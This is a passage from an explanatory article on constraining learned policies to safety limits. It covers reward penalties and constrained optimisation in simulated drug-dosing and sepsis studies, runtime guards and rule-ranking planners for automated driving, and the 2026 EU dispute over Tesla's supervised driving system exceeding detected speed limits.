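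A separate 12-month pilot in Utah covers renewals of long-term psychiatric medication, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. In October 2026 the state added three more pilots, for acne treatment, prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy plans (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). The acne pilot lets an AI from Nolla Health write a patient's first prescription, with three stages of review by doctors (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). A first prescription has no earlier dose to copy, so Nolla's system needs its own dose limits.

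## Making a learned policy keep within a limit

Once developers have chosen dose limits for a system such as Nolla's, they need a way to keep the system within them. Most research on this problem uses reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error. At each step the policy observes a state, such as a patient's vital signs or the traffic around a car, and chooses an action. A formula called the reward scores the result, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the reward. If breaking a limit brings more reward than keeping it, the trained policy will tend to break it. To prevent this, developers can change the reward, add a constraint to the training problem, or check each action before the system carries it out. They also have to decide what the system should do when it can't obey every rule at once.

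### Putting a price on breaches

The simplest method subtracts a penalty from the reward:

total reward = task reward − λ × number of breaches

The developers choose λ (lambda), the penalty for each breach. Yuan (2026), in *Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning for Phase I Dose Allocation*, tested such a penalty in simulated trials of cancer drugs. The goal of each trial is to find the dose whose risk of severe side effects is closest to a target of 25% or 30% without exceeding it. Patients join in groups of three, and after each group the policy raises the dose by one level, lowers it by one level or leaves it unchanged. At the end, a fixed statistical procedure recommends a dose. The reward is 1 for a correct recommendation and −1 for a wrong one, minus 0.05 for each severe side effect.

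| Method, in simulated trials | Patients given a dose above the safe level | Trials with the right conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained with the penalty | 18–19% | 56–57% |
| Policy trained without it | 32–36% | About 60% |
| Four conventional trial designs | 27–29% | 59–60% |

The penalty nearly halved the share of patients who received a dose above the safe level, but it also led to a few more wrong conclusions. Almost one patient in five still received too high a dose. Some of this is unavoidable, because the only way to find out in a trial that a dose is too high is to give it to somebody.

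A correct recommendation scores 2 points more than a wrong one, as much as avoiding 40 severe side effects. The smallest trials had 24 patients, so even if every one of them had a severe side effect, the penalties would total 1.2 points. The policy can always score higher by harming patients if doing so makes a correct recommendation sufficiently more likely.

A larger penalty would make the policy more careful, but it could also make it useless. If side effects are penalized heavily enough, the best policy is to stop the trial immediately. The simulations showed a hint of this, with the penalty raising the rate of wrongly abandoned trials from under 1% to between 2% and 4%. The results also varied between training runs that used the same penalty weight λ, so a developer can't calculate the breach rate from λ. The penalty applies only during training, and nothing checks the policy's choices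 once it is in use. Yuan therefore calls the penalty a soft constraint and claims no formal guarantee.

### Limiting the average

Developers often know how much harm they can accept but not what price would produce it. They can then state the problem as a constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds a cost and a bound *d*:

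maximise E[total reward], subject to E[total cost] ≤ *d*

E stands for the expected value, which is the average over everything that might happen. The usual way to solve the problem is with a Lagrange multiplier. This is the same λ as before, except that training adjusts it after each round:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (average cost − *d*))

The small number η (eta) controls how fast λ changes. Suppose the bound is three severe side effects per trial and the current policy averages five. With η at 0.01, λ rises by 0.02, and it keeps rising until the average falls to three. If the average drops below three, λ falls. When this process settles, the developers have a policy whose average is within the bound, without having had to guess the right value of λ.

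But a policy can satisfy a constraint on the average and still exceed a legal limit in individual cases. Suppose a drug has a maximum dose of 100 mg, and a policy gives 80 mg to 90% of patients and 200 mg to the other 10%. The mean dose is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 200 = 92 mg, which is below the maximum, but one patient in ten gets twice the maximum.

| Constraint | Formula | Result for this policy |
|---|---|---|
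| On the average | E[dose] ≤ 100 mg | Passes, at 92 mg |
| On the probability of a breach | Pr(dose > 100 mg) ≤ 1% | Fails, at 10% |
| On every dose | dose ≤ 100 mg, always | Fails |

The maximum on a drug label or a speed sign belongs in the last row, because staying below it on one occasion doesn't permit exceeding it on another. For example, a low dose for one patient doesn't justify a high dose for another.

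A constrained Markov decision process can get close to the second row if the developers choose the cost well, for example by setting it to 1 for each dose above 100 mg and 0 for every other dose. The expected number of breaches per patient is at least as large as the probability of having any breach, so a bound of 0.01 on the expected number keeps at least 99% of patients free of breaches. The policy in the example fails because its expected number of breaches per patient is 0.1.

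The period the probability covers also matters. If every decision carries a 1% risk of a breach and a patient's treatment involves 18 decisions, about 17% of patients will have at least one breach, assuming the risks are independent. A constraint on the whole course of treatment is therefore much stricter than the same percentage applied to each decision.

Setting the bound to zero may not produce the third row, because training estimates the cost from a finite number of trials, and a rare breach may never occur in them. If 1,000 simulated patients go through treatment without a breach, the true rate could still be about 3 in 1,000.

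### Learning sepsis treatment from old records

Doctors can't let a policy learn by trial and error on patients, so most medical research of this kind uses existing records. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses records from 18,923 intensive-care stays of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours, the policy chooses an amount of intravenous fluid and a dose of vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. The reward is higher when the patient's organs work better.

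The researchers set two safety constraints, oxygen saturation of at least 92% and urine output of at least 0.5 ml per kilogram per hour. Both limit the patient's condition rather than the dose. The formula bounds an expected total cost, so it allows some patients to fall below these levels as long as the average stays within the bound.

A third constraint addresses errors in the model of patients that the policy practises on. The model is built from old records and can be badly wrong about treatments that doctors never gave. The researchers therefore trained a "guardian", a classifier that flags combinations of patient state and treatment that are rare or absent in the data. Each flagged combination adds to a total, and the policy has to keep the expected total below a bound.

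With only the two medical constraints, the policy almost never agreed with the doctors' decisions and, by one measure, changed the vasopressor dose about twelve times as sharply as they did. With the guardian added, it agreed with the doctors about 55% of the time and changed doses about as smoothly as they did. Its estimated mortality was 1.4%, compared with 6.3% for the treatment the patients actually received.

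No patient received the policy's treatment, so the 78% is calculated from old records. The guardian makes that figure more believable by keeping the policy close to what doctors have tried, but it can also pass a common mistake and flag a good treatment that is rarely used.

Yan and colleagues also prove that, with enough data, the policy will probably stay within states like those in the records for a chosen number of steps. The theorem seems to misstate how much data is enough. For a margin of 0.01 and 99% confidence, the stated formula requires only 16 records, but the inequality they derive in the proof requires about 23,000. Their data set may well be large enough for either, but the proof assumes that records are independent, and successive records from one patient aren't. Staying within familiar states also doesn't guarantee safety, since many patients in the records died.

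The four-hour step is another reason for caution. Doctors adjust treatment whenever they need to, but researchers usually sort the records into equal time slots and average the measurements in each. Suppose a patient's blood glucose reads 50, 110, 140 and 100 mg/dL over four hours. The average is a healthy 100, so the averaged record would satisfy a constraint that glucose must never fall below 70. Averaging over time hides the dangerous low in the same way that averaging over patients does.

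Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, measured how often such distortions occur. They searched the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin for cases where staff changed the insulin rate in response to a high or low glucose reading. Staff typically responded to a high reading within about 14 minutes, so the reading and the response often fell into the same slot. In more than 70% of cases, sorting the data then reversed the apparent order of the reading and the response. In the data a policy learns from, the insulin change would then appear to come first and to cause the glucose reading.

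The researchers then ran a trial with 30 virtual diabetes patients in a simulator that the FDA accepts in place of some animal studies. One policy acted as the clinician, making decisions at random intervals of 10 minutes to two hours, and three standard algorithms learned from its records. The two algorithms designed to improve on past decisions clearly outperformed the simulated clinician when they learned from the original records. When they learned from four-hour slots, all three algorithms did worse than the clinician, and up to 60% worse than they had with the original records.

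The usual test on old records did not reveal this. For policies trained on slotted data, it predicted results 1.5 to 3 times better than they achieved in the simulator. This shows how the way researchers prepare data can produce a favourable estimate. It isn't a direct test of the sepsis policy, because Frost and colleagues studied algorithms that learn without a model of the patient, and the random intervals in their simulator were less realistic than a doctor's timing. Estimates from old records are usually the only evidence of how well a medical policy works. Of 50 medical studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 43 had put their data into regular slots and only three had tested a policy on patients in a prospective trial.

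### Checking each action before it happens

For a runtime guard, let *A*(*s*) be the set of actions that the encoded limits allow in state *s*. When the policy proposes an action *a*, the guard can respond in two ways:

- blocking: carry out *a* if it is in *A*(*s*), and otherwise carry out a fallback;
- projection: carry out the action in *A*(*s*) that is closest to *a*.

If the policy proposes 130 mg and the maximum is 100 mg, a blocking guard might withhold the dose and call a doctor, while a projecting guard gives 100 mg. Some devices already make real-time corrections; the six-unit cap in Control-IQ, for example, is a projection. Yan and colleagues, however, consider such corrections infeasible in medical treatment.

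This guarantee is much stronger than one that holds only on average, because every action the system carries out lies in *A*(*s*), as long as *A*(*s*) contains at least one action and the guard knows the true state. But keeping each action within a limit can still spoil a plan. Suppose a car is overtaking a tractor doing 40 km/h and has to gain 40 metres on it before moving back in. At the planned 58 km/h, this takes 8 seconds. If a guard cuts the speed to 50 km/h, it takes more than 14 seconds, all of them in the oncoming lane. The plan was unlawful from the start and should have been rejected before the car pulled out.

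A guard therefore has to look ahead. SanDRA, Lin and colleagues' system, does this for driving decisions made by a language model. Software describes the traffic to the model in words, and the model ranks three manoeuvres, each combining a change of speed with a choice of lane. The system turns each manoeuvre into a temporal logic formula and adds the traffic rules.

It then applies reachability analysis. The program calculates every state the car could be in at the next moment, given its current position and speed and how hard it can brake, accelerate and steer. It deletes the states that would overlap with another vehicle or break the formula, and repeats the calculation from those that remain. If no states are left at any point in the next few seconds, the manoeuvre can't succeed and the guard rejects it. The car carries out the first manoeuvre that passes. If all three fail, it follows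 an emergency plan that brings it to a safe state, such as a standstill.

In one simulated case, a car was approaching a junction in a German town at 28 km/h, and the language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, was instructed to "drive faster". Its first choice was to accelerate into the right-hand lane, but after 2.4 seconds every state the car could reach overlapped with the vehicle ahead. Its second choice, changing lanes at the same speed, also led to a collision. The third, slowing down in the same lane, avoided a collision but failed when the researchers added the traffic rules. The car was going too fast to restore a safe distance without braking abruptly, and another rule forbids abrupt braking without a reason. The guard therefore fell back on the emergency stop.

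The calculation depends heavily on where the other vehicles might go. The researchers tried predicting only the most likely path of each vehicle, and also predicting every position it could reach under the assumed limits on its behaviour. They compared both methods with DiLu, an earlier language-model driver that has no such guard. The table shows the results on a crowded four-lane simulated highway, where each run lasted 30 steps, or about six seconds.

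| System | Runs without a collision | Steps that were collision-free and obeyed all three rules | Steps spent in emergency braking | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53% | 8.0 of 30 | Not applicable | 95 m |
| SanDRA, most likely paths | 73% | 10.9 | 7% | 94 m |
| The same, with traffic rules | 97% | 19.9 | 25% | 68 m |
| SanDRA, all possible positions | 100% | 14.1 | 7% | 89 m |
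| The same, with traffic rules | 100% | 20.9 | 27% | 70 m |

Guarding against every possible position eliminated collisions here and in the two other traffic settings. The 90 short runs in total are too few to rule out rare crashes, so the case for safety depends mainly on the mathematical argument. Part of that argument needs care because the program slightly overestimates the set of reachable states. An empty set therefore proves that a manoeuvre is impossible, but a non-empty set doesn't strictly prove that the car can complete it. The guarantee relies on always having the emergency plan ready.

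Obeying the law was harder than avoiding collisions. Every system kept to the speed limit in all its runs, but even the best version of SanDRA obeyed all three rules in only about 21 of 30 steps. Most runs began with the car too close to the vehicle ahead, and cautious predictions sometimes made it brake unnecessarily. Adding the rules also made the car spend about a quarter of its time in emergency braking, which passengers would not tolerate and which would endanger the traffic behind. The car would probably do much less emergency braking if it started at a lawful distance from the vehicle ahead.

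Lin and colleagues also tested whether it was enough to put the three rules in the language model's prompt. In 800 scenes from recorded city traffic, this made the model's suggestions only slightly safer. They concluded that the check itself has to contain the rules. The check took about 0.03 seconds on average, while GPT-4o took 5.6 seconds to suggest the manoeuvres. A car doing 50 km/h travels 77 metres in those 5.6 seconds. A much smaller model answered in 0.67 seconds, and checking all 12 possible combinations without any language model was faster still.

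*Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support* (Qin, Yu and Wang, 2025) describes a simpler guard for medicine. The policy recommends treatments to a "digital twin", a model that predicts how a patient will respond. Before the system applies a recommendation, a safety gate checks vital signs, dose bounds, drug combinations and data quality. If a check fails, the system switches to a conservative treatment. Very low oxygen saturation also triggers a request for an expert's opinion.

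All the patients were synthetic. The researchers compared five algorithms, and at least 99.9% of each one's recommendations passed the gate. One algorithm earned less than half the reward of the others, so a policy can pass the gate and still treat patients much worse. A pass rate that is nearly perfect for every algorithm can't distinguish a safe policy from a harmful one that stays within the listed limits. The algorithms chose among five treatments but didn't choose doses, so the experiments didn't test the dose bounds. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on how realistic the simulator is and that the gate's thresholds are fixed, although a safe blood pressure for one patient may be dangerous for another.

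### Ranking the rules

SanDRA's emergency stop is reasonable when every option breaks a rule for a few seconds, but poor when the conflict lasts. For example, if a broken-down vehicle blocks a lane beside a solid line, a car that never crosses a solid line will wait until the vehicle is towed.

Ranking the rules, as in the "rulebooks" that Manas and colleagues describe, would let the car cross the line. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner that ranks rules in this way. The planner calculates how badly each possible manoeuvre would break each rule, then compares the manoeuvres "lexicographically", as a dictionary orders words. It compares them on the highest-ranked rule first and considers the next rule only if there is a tie.

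The paper uses the example of a broken-down vehicle and ranks avoiding a collision first, making progress second and staying in the lane third. The table uses the paper's numbers and treats the lane boundary as a solid line. Higher numbers mean worse breaches.

| Manoeuvre | Collision | Lack of progress | Crossing the line | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass and return to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
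| Pass, but not return fully | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Pass and stay out | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Wait behind the vehicle | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Hit the vehicle | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

Passing and returning is best. Waiting is the only collision-free manoeuvre that respects the line, but it loses on progress, which ranks higher.

The planner combines the penalties into one score, 32 × collision + 4 × progress + line, with weights derived from the ranking. Progress can score at most 6 and the line at most 3, so together they can add no more than 27, which is less than the 32 for a collision. No amount of delay can therefore outweigh a collision. In a small cancer trial, by contrast, a better recommendation could outweigh any number of side effects.

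Halder and colleagues sort the size of each breach into bands so that tiny differences don't decide the ranking. Without bands, a manoeuvre that scored 3.005 on the first rule and 100 on the second would rank above one that scored 3.006 and 2. With bands, the planner can treat exceeding the speed limit by 0.5 km/h and by 1 km/h as equal and compare the manoeuvres on the next rule. But whoever sets the bands is deciding which breaches of the law don't matter, much as the student programmers did when they chose a tolerance.

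The usual robustness score doesn't measure how long a breach lasts. The planner's score adds a term for duration, so a car improves its score by returning to its lane. A weight sets how many seconds over the line count as much as one metre over it.

The researchers tested the planner with 12 ranked rules in 1,750 simulated traffic scenes. They compared it with the standard method, which optimises the first rule, then the second without making the first worse, and so on down the list. The standard method took 4.9 seconds on average and found no solution in 51% of the scenes. Where it did find one, the new planner's solution was of almost the same quality and took 0.38 seconds. That is still too slow for the test, in which the car makes a new plan every 0.2 seconds. Nobody has tried the planner on a road. It searches for manoeuvres by optimisation and contains no learned policy, though the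 same scores could rank manoeuvres that a learned policy proposes.

The guarantee is useful only if the ranking is right. In the test with 12 rules, staying in the lane ranked sixth, keeping up with traffic tenth and keeping to the schedule twelfth. With that order, a car behind a broken-down vehicle would wait, because no gain in progress could justify crossing the line. In the three-rule example, progress ranks above not crossing the line, so the car goes round. Both rankings come from the same paper, and each leads to the wrong action in some situation. With the three-rule ranking, the car would also cross a solid line to pass a slow cyclist on a blind bend if it predicted no collision.

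A strict ranking can't express that crossing is acceptable for a vehicle that will not move but unacceptable for one that will, so the encoder has to write that distinction into the rules as an exception. Halder and colleagues propose that a safety operator or an automated checker approve each deliberate breach, rather than let the planner decide alone, and that the car carry out an emergency manoeuvre if approval doesn't come.

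### What the guarantees assume

In one simulated scene, a car turning left at a junction gave way to an ambulance and began to cross when the way looked clear. An impatient driver then cut in front, and the car had to brake hard. The planner had assumed that every other vehicle would keep its current speed, and its ranking of the possible manoeuvres would have been correct if the other driver had stayed put.

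SanDRA's predictions are far more cautious, but its proof covers other vehicles only if they keep to the maximum acceleration and traffic rules that the program assumes. The sepsis policy meets its constraints in a model of patients that the researchers estimated from hospital records. Each system checks the constraint against the state that sensors or records supply, and uses a model to predict what happens next.

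Developers can allow for errors whose size they know. Yan and colleagues show that a policy will probably meet the real bound if training uses a stricter one, with a margin that covers the error in the model. The same idea works for measurements. If a sensor's oxygen reading can be 3 percentage points too high, the policy has to keep the reading at 95% or above to ensure a true level of at least 92%. But a margin doesn't help when the camera fails to detect a pedestrian or nobody enters a drug in the record. The guard will then approve an action that breaches the limit and log it as compliant.

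## How far above the speed limit a car may be programmed to drive

A car can keep only to the speed limit it has detected, using cameras, a digital map or both. A camera can read a temporary sign at roadworks that no map contains, but it may miss a sign behind a lorry or read one meant for an exit lane. A map provides a limit even where no sign is in view, but it goes out of date when an authority changes the limit.

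When the camera and the map give different speed limits, the software needs a rule for choosing between them. The table shows the results of three simple rules in four invented situations, with all figures in km/h.

| Situation | True limit | Camera | Map | Take the lower | Trust the camera | Trust the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roadworks | 30 | 30 | 50 | 30 | 30 | 50 |
| Exit-lane sign beside a motorway | 120 | 60 | 120 | 60 | 60 | 120 |
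| Limit recently raised | 70 | 70 | 50 | 50 | 70 | 50 |
| New 30 zone, sign hidden by a lorry | 30 | 50, from the last sign | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Every rule gets at least two of the four wrong. Taking the lower figure is legally safest, but a car that suddenly slows to 60 on a motorway may be hit from behind.

Intelligent Speed Assistance, which is mandatory in new EU cars, has the same problem with less at stake. The European Commission's regulation lets manufacturers choose between a sound, a vibration, an accelerator pedal that pushes back and an automatic reduction in power. The driver can override all of them, so a misread sign usually causes only an annoying warning, whereas in a car that drives itself it changes the car's speed.

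Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard, which presents the carmaker's case for EU approval of its supervised driving system, provides some evidence on speed-sign detection. Tesla drove six city routes 611 times in total, with a safety driver ready to take over. The system passed 98.1% of 3,539 tests involving digital speed signs, but only 87% of 248 in what appear to be one city's daytime runs. A test counted as failed when the safety driver had to intervene, so the score depends on the driver's judgement and doesn't directly measure how often the car read the number correctly. The cars also drove past the same signs many times. Tesla's manual tells drivers not to rely solely on the system for speed limits, according to Hiru News.

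### What Tesla asked Europe to allow

The system steers, accelerates and brakes on motorways and city streets while the driver watches the road. Tesla sold it as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, and now calls it Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. UN Regulation 171 sets the technical requirements for such systems. FSD did not meet all of them, so Tesla applied for an exemption under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, which allows exemptions for new technology if the manufacturer shows that it is at least as safe.

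Tesla requested five exemptions. Two would let the car start manoeuvres itself without asking the driver to hold the wheel, one on highways and one on other roads. A third would let it start them even when the driver seems distracted, and a fourth would let it corner harder. The fifth would let the system raise its maximum speed to suit the surrounding traffic, "even when this exceeds the detected speed limit". Regulation 171 ties that maximum to the limit the car has detected.

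European drivers have had two functions that can take the car above the speed limit. Contextual Max Speed adjusts to the flow of traffic, as the fifth request describes. Speed Offset lets the driver choose a percentage above the limit, originally up to 50%. Tesla's summary of its requests doesn't mention a margin chosen by the driver. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a non-profit that campaigns for safer roads, argues in *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) that the offset is unlawful. It has asked governments to reject both functions.

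Tesla also objects to the regulation more generally. The core of Tesla's system is a neural network that was trained to drive by imitating people. It chooses the car's path by "continuous probabilistic optimization", which Tesla calls incompatible with "traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations". But the regulation applies to the whole car, and a runtime guard can cap whatever speed the network outputs. The offset is itself a deterministic rule that limits the car to a percentage of the detected speed limit.

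Tesla's objection doesn't rule out a speed cap. It is more convincing against rules that interrupt a manoeuvre, as when a guard slows a car halfway through overtaking, but a guard that checks the whole manoeuvre in advance avoids that problem.

### From the Dutch approval to the December vote

RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved the system on 10 April 2026, according to the Finnish transport agency Traficom (2026). The approval was valid only in the Netherlands, though other EU countries could recognise it. RDW had examined the system for more than 18 months. It stressed that a car with FSD is "not self-driving" and that the driver remains responsible.

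In April the Swedish Transport Administration objected to the speeding function in a letter to the Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles, where EU member states will vote on the system. It recommended a vote against the system unless the function was removed, according to *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal. A spokesperson for the administration expected Sweden to vote in favour only if Tesla removed the function. The Swedish Transport Agency, a separate body that represents Sweden on the committee, said in June that it was still working out its position, the story reports. Finland and Norway also had concerns. By June, Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark and Belgium had followed the Netherlands in allowing the system.

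Germany made its support for Tesla's driver-assistance software conditional on a new name and a maximum offset of 10% above the speed limit, according to 凤凰网's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), a Chinese news report. In October its transport minister backed a fast EU-wide approval, and Tesla offered to rename the system, according to Stan's *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software* (2026).

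On 3 November RDW announced that it had approved changes requested by Tesla, including a cut in the maximum offset from 50% to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). RDW's notice confirms the changes and the new name. The table compares the two maximums with the 3% tolerance that manufacturers may allow before Intelligent Speed Assistance warns the driver.

| Speed limit | Warning tolerance (3%) | Offset of 10% | Offset of 50% |
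|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 30.9 | 33 | 45 |
| 50 km/h | 51.5 | 55 | 75 |
| 80 km/h | 82.4 | 88 | 120 |
| 120 km/h | 123.6 | 132 | 180 |

凤凰网 reports that the offset now returns to zero every time the car starts, and that the other speed functions are off by default. The reset may matter as much as the cap. Before, a driver could choose 50% once, and the car would apply it in every 30 zone from then on. Now the driver has to choose an offset again on each trip. The 10% cap is a stronger constraint than the default for the other functions, because drivers can't set a higher offset but can presumably turn those functions back on.

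RDW said that the existing approval documents needed no amendment. The same documents therefore cover both a car that may drive at 75 in a 50 zone and one that may drive at only 55. Approval under Article 39 meant that an authority had judged the system safe enough, but it evidently didn't fix how far above the limit the car could drive.

EU-wide approval needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Ten had approved the system nationally by early November. Italy's backing later that month brought the number of supporters to 12 (Prior, 2026, *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval*). The committee may vote on 15 December (ETSC, 2026, *Q&A*). The changes made in November may not be enough, because the European Commission has confirmed that it requires further safety changes first (Jakobi, 2 December 2026, *Tesla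 Assisted Driving*). On 4 December, *Tesla FSD* (Matta, 2026) reported that the Commission still wanted changes, although Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, hoped for approval before the end of the month.

The vote could turn an exemption for one manufacturer into the rule for all of them. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* points out that if the EU authorises the system, the Commission must propose matching amendments to Regulation 171. ETSC objects that the committee meets behind closed doors, which raises the question of who should have the authority to decide.

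### What Tesla's Study 8 measured

Tesla's evidence for the fifth exemption is Study 8, an analysis of 708 randomly selected moments when its European test cars were driving above the detected speed limit. In each, the system had raised its own maximum speed above that limit, and the car had detected at least one other vehicle ahead or behind, travelling in the same direction. Tesla compared the car's speed with the median speed of the surrounding vehicles and with the speed of the fastest one.

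Tesla had 680 moments left after excluding slow traffic. The car was at or below the median speed in 668 of them (98%). In the other 12, it was slightly above the median but no faster than the fastest vehicle nearby. This is reasonable evidence that the function seldom makes the car the fastest in a group.

The comparison is easier to satisfy than it sounds. In a single lane, a car can't drive faster than the vehicle in front for long, however it is programmed. A vehicle close behind will often be going the same speed as the Tesla because the Tesla is holding it up. If that is the only other vehicle detected, its speed is both the median and the maximum, so the Tesla satisfies the comparison even though it is setting the other vehicle's speed.

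Because Tesla selected only moments when the car was above the limit, the study can't show how often that happens. The results also omit how far above the limit the cars were. A car doing 70 in a 50 zone counts as a success if the cars around it are doing 72. Tesla left out cars with no traffic around them, though a driver's offset is hardest to justify on an empty street. The study covers increases made by the system, so it doesn't support an offset of either 50% or 10%.

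Some of the 708 cars may not have been speeding. Tesla says that the function "corrects for incorrect speed limit determination". A car that detects a limit of 50 km/h and drives at 68 with the rest of the traffic is driving lawfully and sensibly if the real limit is 70, but is breaking the law by 18 km/h if the real limit is 50. Study 8 counts both cases in the same way because it uses the detected limit. Comparing the 708 locations with a corrected map would separate the two cases and show how much of the function's benefit comes from correcting Tesla's own detection errors.

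### What the Brussels test measured

In September 2026 a Belgian road-safety group tested Tesla FSD in Brussels. The group found that the car sped in 55% of the 30 km/h zones, at 44 km/h on average, and tried to pass cyclists illegally (Carscoops, *Belgian Test Finds Tesla FSD Speeding And Trying To Pass Cyclists Illegally*, 2026).

This test compared the car's speed with the legal limit, which Study 8 did not do. The two results don't conflict, because a car doing 44 in a 30 zone fails the Brussels test but passes Tesla's if the cars around it are doing 46.

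The average is just below the 45 km/h that a 50% offset would allow, but the car could also have been following faster traffic or have failed to detect the limit. The explanation matters because the November changes would fix only some of these problems. The new cap would hold a car with an offset to 33 km/h, provided its system had registered the limit as 30. If the system had registered the limit as 50, the car could still drive at 50 with its offset at zero.

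The 55% describes the tested zones and would apply to Brussels as a whole only if those zones were typical. It isn't the share of time that the car spent speeding. Still, even an unrepresentative test can show that a fault exists, and 14 km/h above the limit is too much to be explained by speedometer error.

### What the crash figures add

Neither study counted crashes. Tesla's dashboard reports them, but only for the system as a whole. Its North American figures show 40–69% fewer major collisions per mile with FSD than when people themselves drove Teslas with active safety features. Tesla acknowledges that the comparison doesn't control for weather, time of day or traffic. Drivers may use the system where driving is easier. RDW also warns that the American and European versions are "not comparable one-to-one".

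In Europe, Tesla's test cars drove about 994,000 miles with the system on and had no collisions that Tesla attributed to it. Tesla's trained drivers covered about 1.95 million miles by hand without a collision. These figures can't show that the system is safer than a trained driver, because its true collision rate could still be as high as about three per million miles.

*Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs by RDW and an independent check of Tesla's statistics. By June, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had driven about 24 million km with the system "without any relevant incidents", and RDW had increased Tesla's reporting duty from yearly to monthly. This is better evidence than the manufacturer's figures, but RDW's account doesn't discuss the speed offset, and the system could be safe overall but safer without it.

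### Should an automated car keep up with traffic?

The argument for letting the car exceed the limit has three premises: other drivers exceed it, differences in speed cause crashes, and a human driver is supervising the car. If all three hold, a car that stays at 50 while everyone else does 60 may be more dangerous than one that keeps up.

The premise about other drivers is often true. A driver writing for Electrek objects to a robot "doing exactly 50 in a 50 zone" when traffic flows at 60. But an offset is a fixed percentage that applies with or without traffic. Contextual Max Speed fits the argument better because it depends on the vehicles nearby.

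Cars programmed to match the speed of traffic also influence that speed. Suppose ten cars drive through a 30 zone at 40. If automated cars that keep to 30 replace five of them, the average falls to 35, and some of the drivers behind will have to slow down too. If the replacements match the traffic instead, the average stays at 40. Someone programming a single car can reasonably treat the speed of traffic as given, but a manufacturer with tens of thousands of cars on the road helps set it.

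Research on speed differences gives the second premise some support. In 1964 the American researcher David Solomon found that cars travelling slower or faster than average on rural highways crashed more than cars near the average speed. Later researchers pointed out that many of the slow cars had been turning or slowing for a junction, which makes crashes more likely for other reasons. In a 1997 study of 60 km/h zones in Adelaide, Craig Kloeden and colleagues found that the risk of a crash causing injury roughly doubled with each 5 km/h above the limit, and found no increase in risk for slower cars.

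In a widely used model by the Swedish researcher Göran Nilsson, the number of fatal crashes rises with roughly the fourth power of average speed. If all traffic went 10% faster, fatal crashes would rise by about 46%, since 1.1⁴ is 1.46. The model describes average traffic, so it can't predict the risk of one car with a 10% offset. But it suggests that any benefit from smaller speed differences has to be large to outweigh the harm from higher speeds.

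Whether keeping up with traffic justifies exceeding the limit probably depends on the road. The argument for it is strongest on a motorway, where everyone travels in the same direction and nobody is walking. Even there, drivers already cope with lorries restricted to about 90 km/h, a much larger speed difference than a car at the limit usually creates. In a 30 zone, the people most at risk are on foot or on bicycles, and matching the speed of the car in front does not protect them.

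Suppose a child steps into the road 13.3 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 km/h. With a reaction time of one second and braking at 7 m/s², the car stops just in time.

| Speed when the child appears | Speed on reaching the child |
|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 0 |
| 33 km/h (10% offset) | 18 km/h |
| 44 km/h (Brussels average) | 42 km/h |
| 45 km/h (50% offset) | 43 km/h |

At 44 km/h the car covers 12.2 metres in the one second before it starts to brake. A computer may react faster, which would reduce all these impact speeds, but the faster car would still hit harder. The 10% cap is much better than the 50% cap, though even a few km/h above the limit raise the impact speed.

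An Estonian transport official accepted that speeding was a concern but said the country had approved Tesla's supervised self-driving system because the driver retains ultimate responsibility, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's Supervised Self-driving Tech in Europe over Speeding Concerns*. Denmark also allowed the system. InsideEVs reports that Tesla makes an argument similar to Estonia's, pointing out that the driver can take over at any time.

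This reasoning is stronger than its critics tend to allow. Ordinary cruise control lets a driver select 75 in a 50 zone, and nobody concludes that the manufacturer has authorised speeding, because the driver chose the speed and can be fined for it. If an offset is cruise control expressed as a percentage, banning it would hold a more advanced system to a stricter rule than a simple one. Estonia also treated its national approval and the EU vote as separate questions, and in June it had not decided how to vote.

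A driver using cruise control chooses a speed for a particular road, whereas a driver who sets an offset gives one instruction that the car applies to every speed limit. Someone who sets a 20% offset on a motorway may not be thinking about the school street at the other end of the trip. Resetting the offset each time the car starts reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because one trip can include both roads.

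Supervision is also a poor safeguard against a speed the driver requested. An attentive driver can slow down after noticing that the car has missed a 30 sign, but has no reason to correct a car that is driving 20% over the limit because they told it to. In that case, supervision may determine who is responsible without reducing the car's speed.

There is evidence that drivers supervise less well than the argument assumes. ETSC's *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) cites a US National Transportation Safety Board finding that overreliance on driver assistance contributed to two fatal crashes, and insurance-funded American research that found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. RDW answers that FSD monitors the driver continuously and strictly, and that this makes it at least as safe as other assistance systems. European cars also run different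 software from American ones. The American crashes still weaken any argument that depends on drivers always catching the car's mistakes, but they don't prove that Dutch drivers will stop paying attention.

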